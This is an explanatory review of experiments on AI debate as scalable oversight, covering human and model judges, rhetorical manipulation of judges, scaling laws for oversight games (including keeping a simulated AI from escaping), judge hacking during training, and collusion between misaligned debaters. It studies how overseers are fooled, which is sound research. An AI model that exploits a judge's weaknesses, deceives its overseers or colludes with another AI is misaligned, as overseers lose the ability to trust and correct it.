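Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. No outside expert checked the statements. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction.

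The 507 people were split among five conditions, and the main result comes from 92 of them, who each read one debate alone. Before the debate, 38 chose the true statement (41.3 per cent). Afterwards 53 did (57.6 per cent), because 19 people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and the number who chose the true statement fell from 41 to 39.

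Consultancy changed people's minds at least as often as debate did, but it misled people who started out right about as often as it corrected people who started out wrong. Of those who started out wrong, 35 per cent corrected themselves after a debate and 41 per cent after a consultancy. Of those who started out right, 11 per cent gave up the true statement after a debate and 44 per cent after a consultancy. People's confidence also rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 after a consultancy, although they were no more accurate.

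The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate, because the 92 people happened to start below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and so had more mistakes to correct. Two other groups, totalling 232 people, also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. They gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, the share of correct answers rose by about ten points, from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This makes it fairly clear that debate helped people.

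The models judged nearly all the debates twice, once with each side's argument first.

| Judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
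| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Gemma's score collapsed after the debate because it favoured whichever side it read first. It was right 67.7 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, not far below its score before the debate, but only 27.3 per cent of the time when that argument came second. Llama had the same bias, with scores of 83.3 and 42.4 per cent. These small models' scores are therefore weak evidence about whether false arguments are persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a preference for the second speaker in debates where the speakers took turns, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on both the judge and the format.

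### Why the human and model results are hard to compare

The commercial models answered most of the questions correctly before debate. GPT-5.2 was initially wrong on 15 per cent of questions, and debate removed about 37 per cent of those errors. The 92 people were initially wrong on 59 per cent, and debate removed about 28 per cent of their errors. By that measure debate helped GPT-5.2 more than it helped people, although GPT-5.2's gain in percentage points was only a third as large.

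High starting accuracy can explain a small gain but not a loss, so it doesn't account for the results with Claude Sonnet 4 or the small models. It does suggest another explanation for the human result. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their human judges knew little about the topics, roughly like the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which could not see the story and gained from debate. Part of the difference between people and models here may therefore come from whether the judges already had the facts.

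To make the model judges start from a position closer to a human's, Carro and colleagues instilled a true general belief in half of them and a false one in the other half. The people in the table below already held their beliefs.

| Judge | True belief: before → after (%) | False belief: before → after (%) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | +16.3 |
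| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 95.0 | 17.7 → 26.8 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | −1.5 |

The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are statistically significant, and Gemini's is about as large as the ten points that people gained with all three groups combined. The claim in the paper's title that weaker models do not correct their judgements through debate is too strong for these two models.

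Debate improved accuracy most among people with false beliefs. It affected GPT-5.2 quite differently, making it more accurate when its prompt contained a true belief and less accurate when the belief was false. These two effects nearly cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy changed in the same directions, but by less.

A belief given in a prompt may not work like one a person holds. Before the debate, people's answers to the specific questions matched their general beliefs 67 per cent of the time, while the prompted models' answers matched 87 per cent of the time. The models seem to have applied the belief more like a rule, and the conflicting instructions in the prompt may have added to this. No method in the experiment gives a model the partial knowledge of a person who has, for example, read a headline about nuclear fusion and forgotten the details.

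People and models also differed in how their confidence related to accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those who reported a confidence of at least 75. Discarding less confident verdicts would therefore have raised accuracy, as it did with Khan and colleagues' human judges. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were more confident in answers that fitted the instilled belief, whether or not those answers were true, so high confidence was a sign of error when the belief was false.

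### The same accuracy with different verdicts

A year earlier, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had compared people and models on 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong opinions. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who together completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and could cite reference sources.

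Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it about the same, at 61.4 before and 60.0 after. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained 7 points from debate. The paper's figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the difference between their final scores after debate and after consultancy, and it is large mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

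When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time.

Rahman and colleagues then gave the same task to models. After debate, GPT-4o was right on 69.8 per cent of claims and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 70.7 per cent. Both figures are within a percentage point of the human score, but GPT-4o reached the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9 per cent of cases. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that a model can substitute for a human judge.

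Some agreement would occur even if the model's mistakes had nothing to do with people's. Two judges with these scores and unrelated mistakes would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 ≈ 0.58

The observed agreement is only about ten points higher. If the model's accuracy was the same in this comparison as overall, it made a little under half of the mistakes people made, and about as many that people did not make. Debaters trained against GPT-4o would learn to exploit both kinds of mistake, but only exploiting the shared ones would work on the human judges.

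Rahman and colleagues also gave the models personas that matched the participants' demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. With personas, the models' accuracy after debate rose to about 78 per cent, but their agreement with the participants fell slightly, to 66.1 per cent. After consultancy, the personas raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent.

People also disagree with one another. Two people who read the same debate might reach the same verdict no more than 68 per cent of the time, and the model would then be as good a stand-in for a person as another person. A test of whether the model can replace human judges therefore needs to measure how often people agree with one another as well as how often the model agrees with them.

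GPT-4o was also judging debates between copies of itself. Only the comparison with Qwen used a model that was clearly weaker than the debaters.

### Rhetoric that shifts human verdicts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether four habits of argument sway human judges regardless of the truth, using debates about short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges saw only six speeches based on the story, not the story itself.

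Liu and colleagues produced a plain version of each debate and then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the speaker keeps returning to a fact from its opening speech and treats it as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Fallacies:** the speaker relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones.
- **Jargon:** the speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
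- **Verbosity:** the speaker argues at greater length and adds another supporting reason.

Each manipulation appeared on the truthful side in some debates and on the untruthful side in others. In all, 369 people judged one debate each. When side A had the manipulation, 66.9 per cent of judges chose A, compared with 49.7 per cent when side B had it. The average shift towards the manipulated side was half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2).

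Taken separately, the four manipulations had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant, since only 72 to 76 people judged each kind. The experiment shows that the manipulations worked as a group, but not which of them worked.

Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it is the least clearly a trick. The longer side offered an extra reason with supporting facts, which a sensible judge might well give some weight. The shift is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The shift harms accuracy when the untruthful side uses these techniques more, or more skilfully, than the truthful side. If both debaters learned them equally well, much of the effect might cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not test judges without a debate or with a single consultant, so their results cannot show whether debate is more vulnerable to rhetoric than the alternatives.

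Noticing the manipulation helped judges only a little. About 30 per cent of the people who judged a manipulated debate could say which side had the manipulation. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else, but they were no better at identifying the culprit. Nearly half of the people who read an unmanipulated debate reported bias in it. The most confident judges were no more accurate than the rest, unlike in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

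Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63 per cent of the time) than when it spoke second (41 per cent). Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker, which would resemble the bias in Gemma and Llama. But the speaking order was fixed within each story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke second may have been harder.

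Before any person saw the debates, six models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4, judged every manipulated debate. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. They rewrote the others. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and similar rhetoric without this selection might have a smaller effect.

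The selection helps show whether models can substitute for human judges, because it resembles a mild form of training against model judges. The selected debates shifted people in the same direction as the models, but by less. The same calculation, applied to the model verdicts that Liu and colleagues published, gives an average shift of about 25 points, three times the human figure. Much of that gap must come from the selection itself, because debates had to move these particular models to be included. Liu and colleagues planned a formal comparison of human and model judges but left it out of the paper. A fair comparison would select debates with one set of models, then test them on people and on models from outside that set.

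### Mistakes that more judges do not remove

A judge's random mistakes are a nuisance, but they can be averaged away. Suppose each judge is right with probability *p*, and judges make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and the judges err independently, a majority vote of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of seven about 71 per cent. If all the judges get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time however many vote.

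Mistakes of the second kind, called systematic, matter more in debate than in an ordinary survey because the debaters influence which claims the judge has to decide. If nearly everybody believes a myth, a dishonest debater could arrange its argument so that the final dispute depends on that myth, and a panel of a hundred people would get it wrong. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win in this way. Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries of varied judges as a possible remedy, and they think a protocol has to withstand the claims that a debater could steer towards, which is a harder test than average accuracy. Geoffrey Irving included human judgement in debate among the research areas he proposed to cognitive scientists in 2025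 for a UK AI Security Institute programme.

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had separately read the same debate, and counted the votes. In other conditions, people or models discussed the debate after reading it. The voting rows give the share of groups that were right, and the discussion rows give the share of individual judges who were right.

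| Jury | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | None held |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | None held |
| Small groups of people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Seven judges drawn from five models | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

Majority votes among people were about as accurate as the formula for independent mistakes predicts. If each person is right 58.6 per cent of the time after a debate, as in the combined figures above, a majority of three should be right about 63 per cent of the time. The groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time. With only 72 groups, the close match may be luck, but it is consistent with people making fairly independent mistakes on these topics, about which few of them would have believed the same myth.

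Discussion did not add anything for people except confidence, which rose by about five points while accuracy stayed the same.

Carro and colleagues formed panels of judges from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instilled the same belief in most of the judges on each panel. After the debate, three-judge panels voted correctly 95 per cent of the time when the majority shared a true belief and 12 per cent of the time when it shared a false one. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent, because judges in the minority gave way far more often than judges in the majority, even when the minority was right.

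Mixed panels of seven judges gained 6 points from discussion. Unlike the other panels, they combined judges that ran on different models and had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped. Adding two models to a discussion with one person gave no significant benefit.

A mixed panel is useful only if its members make different mistakes, and capable models may increasingly make similar ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how far the mistakes of two language models overlap after allowing for chance agreement. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One natural explanation would be that developers train most large models on much the same public text and with similar methods.

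Such overlap could distort the results of experiments that use a model in place of a human judge. Debate would look worse than it would with people if the judge shared the debaters' blind spots, and better if the judge understood their reasoning unusually well. Zhou found that judges from three model families came to accept more of the same wrong answers, which suggests shared blind spots.

People also share biases, as the results of Liu and colleagues illustrate. These biases may differ from those that models share, which is a problem for using models in place of human judges. A jury of models might correct a preference for the first speaker but not a human weakness for long arguments, or the reverse.

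### Persuasion without an opponent

Evidence from outside debate research suggests that human judges are easier to sway than the early experimenters assumed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, a persuader argued for a position on British policy in a text chat with a participant, who rated their agreement with the position before and after the chat.

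The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points after they had two coaching sessions, where they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. In a later experiment, the AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The effects on opinion faded from about 13 points to 2 over the following five to ten months.

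The AI's advantage seems to have come from saying more. It averaged 294 words per message and answered at once, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. These limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all conditions the number of claims closely predicted persuasion.

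Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and their suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. A judge who evaluates claims this way could not supervise a single AI by reading its arguments.

Most importantly, these conversations differ from a debate because no equally capable opponent was there to point out false claims. The two sides of a debate also have the same persuasive ability, so a general increase in that ability need not favour either side. Its effect on the judge's accuracy depends on whether it helps the truthful side more, as Khan and colleagues found with their model debaters, or the untruthful side. The policy questions in the conversations also had no answer key, so a shift in opinion could not be scored as right or wrong.

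Consultancy is the closer match. In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues, people with a single adviser shifted their views readily in either direction, which fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people also became more confident as their views shifted.

The persuasion results suggest that people, like model judges, favor longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues capped their critic's speeches for this reason, so a word limit chosen for a model judge is a reasonable starting point for a human one. Shorter speeches also help the opponent and the judge, because 12 claims are easier to answer than 37 and the replies are easier to follow. Nobody has yet trained debaters against human judges to find out whether a word limit would be enough.

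## Whether results can be extrapolated to larger capability gaps

Even if a weak model judged debates exactly as a person would, experiments could test only the capability gaps between existing models. The gap between people and a superhuman system may be much larger. To forecast how well debate would work at that gap, researchers need a numerical measure of the gap, a measured outcome such as judge accuracy, and a relation between the two that still holds outside the range of their data.

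Many debate experiments don't put a number on the capability gap. Carro and colleagues relied on benchmark rank, so they could say only that the gap was largest for their human and open-source judges and smallest for the proprietary models. This ordering can't show what would happen if the gap doubled. Elasky and colleagues quantified the gap between critic and judge, but for only five pairings.

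Task scores are often hard to predict from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that scores followed smoothly from loss on only 18 of 46 ordinary language tasks. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Sudden improvements are especially hard to forecast because small models' scores show no sign of them. Whether a trend appears can also depend on the range of models tested. Scores on BoolQ showed no trend in one group of models but showed one in another group that covered a wider range. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better metrics remove some of this irregularity but not all of it. Each of these tasks involves one model, whereas a forecast about debate has to predict the performance of both the judge and the debaters.

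### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explicit model of how oversight depends on the capability gap. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable adversary. Each language model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It also has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as adversary, which Engels and colleagues calculated by having the models play each other.

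The game ratings use the same Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters, so the overseer's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two ratings. The overseer succeeds 50 per cent of the time when the ratings are equal, 36 per cent when the adversary is 100 points ahead, and 9 per cent when the adversary is 400 points ahead.

The rest of the model links skill in the game to general capability. Below some level of capability, a language model cannot play the game at all, and its game rating stays at a floor. Above that level, the rating rises linearly with capability until the language model plays as well as the game allows, and then stays at a ceiling. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so becoming more intelligent would not help either of them. Engels and colleagues first checked this shape on a simple counting game and saw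 all three parts of the curve.

They then applied the model to debate and three other games. The debates covered 80 questions from QuALITY, BoolQ, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA. The judge could not see the source texts and won by choosing the right answer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Forecast success at a 400-point gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7 |
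| Mafia | Identify the killer hidden among the players | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5 |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Both improve, adversaries faster | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Both improve, overseers faster | 9.4 |

Engels and colleagues consider the debate result very promising for oversight, and compare it to the earlier finding that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. But the debaters may have become better at deceiving the judge even though their ratings stayed flat. Each model's rating covers both sides of the debate, so any gain in skill may have helped the honest and the dishonest debater about equally.

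The forecasts in the last column allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose both game ratings rise point for point with general capability, and an overseer leads by 400 game points when the two players are equally capable. If the target's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's, the two are level in the game, so a single step succeeds half the time. With a model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56 per cent, because the added risk of failure from another step outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

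This arithmetic assumes that the steps fail independently and that a model which passes inspection can be trusted to inspect the next. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and acknowledge that errors might compound across steps. They also created the adversaries by telling models to deceive, which may not reliably show how models that have learned to deceive would behave.

### How the forecast depends on the fitted shape

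Debate's forecast, 51.7 per cent, is far higher than the others, but Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. If the figure comes from a single step of oversight, debate at that gap is barely better than chance.

The figure is already an extrapolation. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (a version of ChatGPT-4o), so no judge in the experiment was more than 274 points below its debaters. To estimate results for the larger gap, Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines and assumed that no rating had reached its ceiling.

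An invented example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose an overseer leads an equally capable adversary by 100 game points, and researchers have data only for gaps of up to 200 points in general rating. The table gives the overseer's percentage chance of success for four ways the adversary's skill might change. Where the skill rises, it rises by half a game point for each point of general rating.

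| Gap in general rating | Keeps rising | Rises, then levels off at 200 | Stays flat | Stays flat, then rises from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| 400 | 36 | 50 | 64 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 50 | 64 | 15 |

The first two curves agree wherever the researchers have data, but at a gap of 1,000 points one predicts a success rate of 50% and the other about 9%. The last two also agree up to 200 points and then diverge.

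Engels and colleagues chose between shapes with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

AIC = 2 × (*k* − ln *L*)

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve, and the curve with the lowest AIC is preferred. A straight line has two parameters, and a floor or a ceiling adds a third, so the more complicated curve is preferred only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as likely. If no model in the experiment is close to the ceiling, a curve with a ceiling fits no better than a line, so the line has the lower AIC. Choosing the line is then a sensible way to describe the data, but it is not evidence that the ceiling doesn't exist.

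The debaters' flat line has the same ambiguity. They may have reached a ceiling, in which case stronger debaters would be no more dangerous to the judge. Or they may all still be too unskilled at misleading a judge for differences between them to show, in which case stronger models might start to do better at it. The BoolQ example from Lourie and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that 274 points is too narrow a range for the trend to be visible.

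The paper and the researchers' online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, also differ on what happens at very large gaps. In the paper, success in debate levels off near 50 per cent, while the summary says that success in the researchers' games quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. The Elo formula alone predicts a fall towards zero as the adversary's lead keeps growing, because it doesn't account for a judge who ignores the arguments and guesses. A forecast for debate needs to include the success rate a judge could get by guessing, and to allow for debaters who can make the judge do worse than that.

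### The gap or the judge's own quality

All of this assumes that how well oversight works depends on the capability gap between debater and judge, but the judge's own quality might matter more. People will not get much better at judging while AI systems improve, so oversight will keep getting worse if it depends on the gap. If it depends on the judge's quality instead, a judge who is good enough for today's debaters may remain good enough for stronger ones.

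A simple formula shows why most experiments can't tell these apart. Write *J* for the judge's capability and *D* for the debaters':

outcome = *a* + *b* × *J* + *c* × *D*

If only the gap matters, raising both capabilities equally changes nothing, so *c*, the effect of debater capability, equals −*b*, where *b* is the effect of judge capability. If only the judge matters, *c* is zero. An experiment with one debater and several judges can estimate *b* but not *c*. Kenton and colleagues found that a further weakened judge was hacked faster, but weakening the judge also widened the gap, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

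Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied both the judge and the model being trained, but didn't use debate. Wang trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve primary-school arithmetic problems, using a frozen judge's approval as the reward. The judge saw a problem and a solution and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang used eight judges from four model series, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings of judge and trained model, and ran each pairing two to four times.

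He measured judge quality before training by the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To measure how deeply the trained model hacked the judge, he compared the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted with the share it had accepted at the start:

depth = (share accepted now − share accepted at the start) ÷ (1 − share accepted at the start)

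The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, at first accepted 22 per cent of the larger model's wrong answers and later accepted 54 per cent. The depth is 0.32 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.41, which means that training reduced the share of wrong answers the judge rejected by about two-fifths. In one case, the judge accepted an answer that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

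Before running the combinations with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang picked two pairs for which the accounts make different predictions. His judges were mostly stronger than the models in training, so the gap here is the judge's lead over the model. He calculated it as the difference between the judge's AUC and the model's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. If the gap determines how long a judge holds out, a judge with a larger lead should hold out at least as long as one with a smaller lead.

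| Model in training and judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1:** 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B and Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| **Pair 2:** 0.5B and Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened in both pairs. The judge with the larger lead was hacked 3.5 times sooner in the first pair and about twice as soon in the second. In each pair, the judge with the higher AUC took longer to be hacked and was hacked less severely by the end.

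Across all 12 combinations, the Spearman rank correlation between AUC and final depth was −0.69, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that better judges were always less deeply hacked. The correlation between the gap and final depth was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. The speed of hacking had no clear correlation with either AUC or the gap.

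Even so, Wang could not formally separate the two accounts. The difference between −0.69 and −0.30 could be due to chance, since its interval reaches zero. The measures are also closely related with only two models in training, because the gap is the judge's AUC in log-odds minus a fixed number for each model. The evidence against the gap account therefore comes mostly from the two pairs.

The experiment also barely tests the situation scalable oversight is meant for, in which the judge is much weaker than the model it supervises. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. It was only slightly weaker, solving 58.5 per cent of the problems against 61 per cent for the model it judged. Wang saw no sign that this gap had an effect, but hacking with the comparison judge had already reached a depth of 0.97,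 which left almost no room for it to go deeper. A much weaker judge might fail in ways that none of these judges did.

### What other crossed experiments add

Earlier work on reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings, also suggests that a stronger model does not necessarily exploit its evaluator more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its score from the reward model and its true score was almost the same as for the smaller one. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the reward model faster.

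In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that a judge model preferred, then scored the stories with a separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator trained on Reddit votes. For a 4-billion-parameter writer, increasing the judge's size improved the scores even when the judge was already larger than the writer. This fits the idea that the judge's own quality matters.

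The writer's size also mattered, at least with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. With a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, the two smallest writers were still near their best scores when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter writer's score peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter writer's around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not establish why the scores fell. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger writers scored higher.

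Their results are also a reason not to rely on a judge's accuracy before training. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the evaluator more often on a fixed set of stories than verdict-only judges did, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. A partly trained judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy was a better source of rewards than a later version with 82.3 per cent. The AUC that predicted depth in Wang's experiment is likewise measured before training, so it might not predict as well for other tasks or judges. However, Raychev and colleagues' ranking is uncertain. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the writer trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 cases, close to an even split.

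*FormalJudge* (2026) reports a fuller comparison without training. Four Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each judged whether records of work by agents of the same four sizes contained deception. These judges were less accurate when judging larger agents, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. In the formula above, both *b* and *c* were nonzero, so a forecast based on the judge alone would have been too optimistic.

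The evidence that a better judge helps is fairly consistent across these experiments, but the effect of a stronger opponent varies. It may depend on the task, the type of judge, and whether the opponent is trained against the judge. None of the three experiments used debate, where a stronger model also supplies a stronger critic, so debate might change the sign of *c*, as its supporters hope.

### Testing a forecast before relying on it

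To find out whether results extrapolate to larger capability gaps, researchers would need to vary judges and debaters independently. Elasky and colleagues varied the judge by giving the same debates to a stronger one. A grid would also vary the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. In the hypothetical grid below, each number is the debaters' capability minus the judge's.

| | Debaters at level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
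|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at level 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** | **4** |
| Judge at level 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| Judge at level 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If only the gap matters, results should be the same along each diagonal, such as the three cells with a gap of 1, whereas if only the judge matters, they should be the same along each row. Researchers could not distinguish between these possibilities with results from a single row or column.

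The three cells in bold have the largest gaps and can serve as a test of extrapolation. Researchers would fit their curve to the other nine cells, record its predictions for these three, and only then run them. Fitting the curve to all twelve would show only that it can describe known results. The fit by Raychev and colleagues, for instance, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation among 16 configurations, but they present it as a summary of those configurations, not a prediction for others.

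Wang compared several measures, all available before training, to see which best predicted hacking in eight combinations of judge and model. The best predictor was the calibration slope, which describes how quickly the chance that an answer is right rises with the judge's score. Ignoring signs, its correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the AUC. Wang then fixed the fitted curves and trained the smaller model against three new judges.

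On the new judges, the calibration slope's predictions of depth were off by 0.19 on average, twice the AUC's error of 0.095. The slope also ranked one pair of judges in the wrong order, while the AUC ranked all three judges correctly. Three judges are too few to show that the AUC is the better measure, since a random ranking would be right one time in six. But the slope clearly predicted less well than its near-perfect correlation had suggested. The test held out new judges rather than larger capability gaps, so it provides little evidence about whether results extrapolate to superhuman AI.

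It also showed that parameter count is a poor measure of capability for the axes of such a grid. Within each model family, the larger judge was less deeply hacked. But among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final depth of hacking was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo when the smaller model was being trained. A forecast that treated these judges as equally capable would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

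Researchers could start with existing data from Engels and colleagues, whose results form a grid because their models played both roles. They could fit the curves to pairs less than, say, 150 points apart and check how well the curves predict the rest. They could also use the much stronger models that have appeared since 2025 as debaters with the original judges. This would directly test the forecast for a 400-point gap and show whether the debaters' flat line was a ceiling or a floor.

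## Objections to predicting superhuman behaviour from these experiments, and the replies

A forecast could pass every test on existing models and still be wrong about superhuman AI. The experiments found that debate made a weak model more accurate, but we need five more premises to conclude that debate would let people supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves.

| Premise | State of the evidence |
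|---|---|
| The gap between judge and debaters is of the right kind | Debate has helped most reliably when experimenters hid a text from the judge, but superhuman AI would also reason better |
| The judge errs as people do | GPT-4o and human judges were about equally accurate on claims about COVID-19 but agreed on only 68 per cent of verdicts |
| The debaters try as hard and as strategically as future ones would | Most debaters deceive only when their instructions or assigned answers require it |
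| Tasks with known answers resemble tasks without them | Nearly all experiments use questions with an answer key |
| The trend continues as the gap grows | Curves that agree on existing data give very different forecasts for larger gaps |

If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed, because a difference between the experiment and the real case can also favour debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people gained from debates that left most model judges no more accurate.

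### Debaters that might not try to win

A judge's verdict is informative only if both debaters try to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is true even in theory, and that two AI systems that were already misaligned, with aims their developers did not intend, could easily collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose debate mainly as a training method. Training would start with models not yet misaligned enough to collude, and the rewards would discourage them from learning to collude.

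The rewards can do this because one debater's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong solution 90 per cent of the time if the critic says nothing useful, and 30 per cent of the time if the critic names the error. The critic's average reward is then 0.1 if it says nothing useful and 0.7 if it names the error. If it names the error even occasionally, training will make it do so more often.

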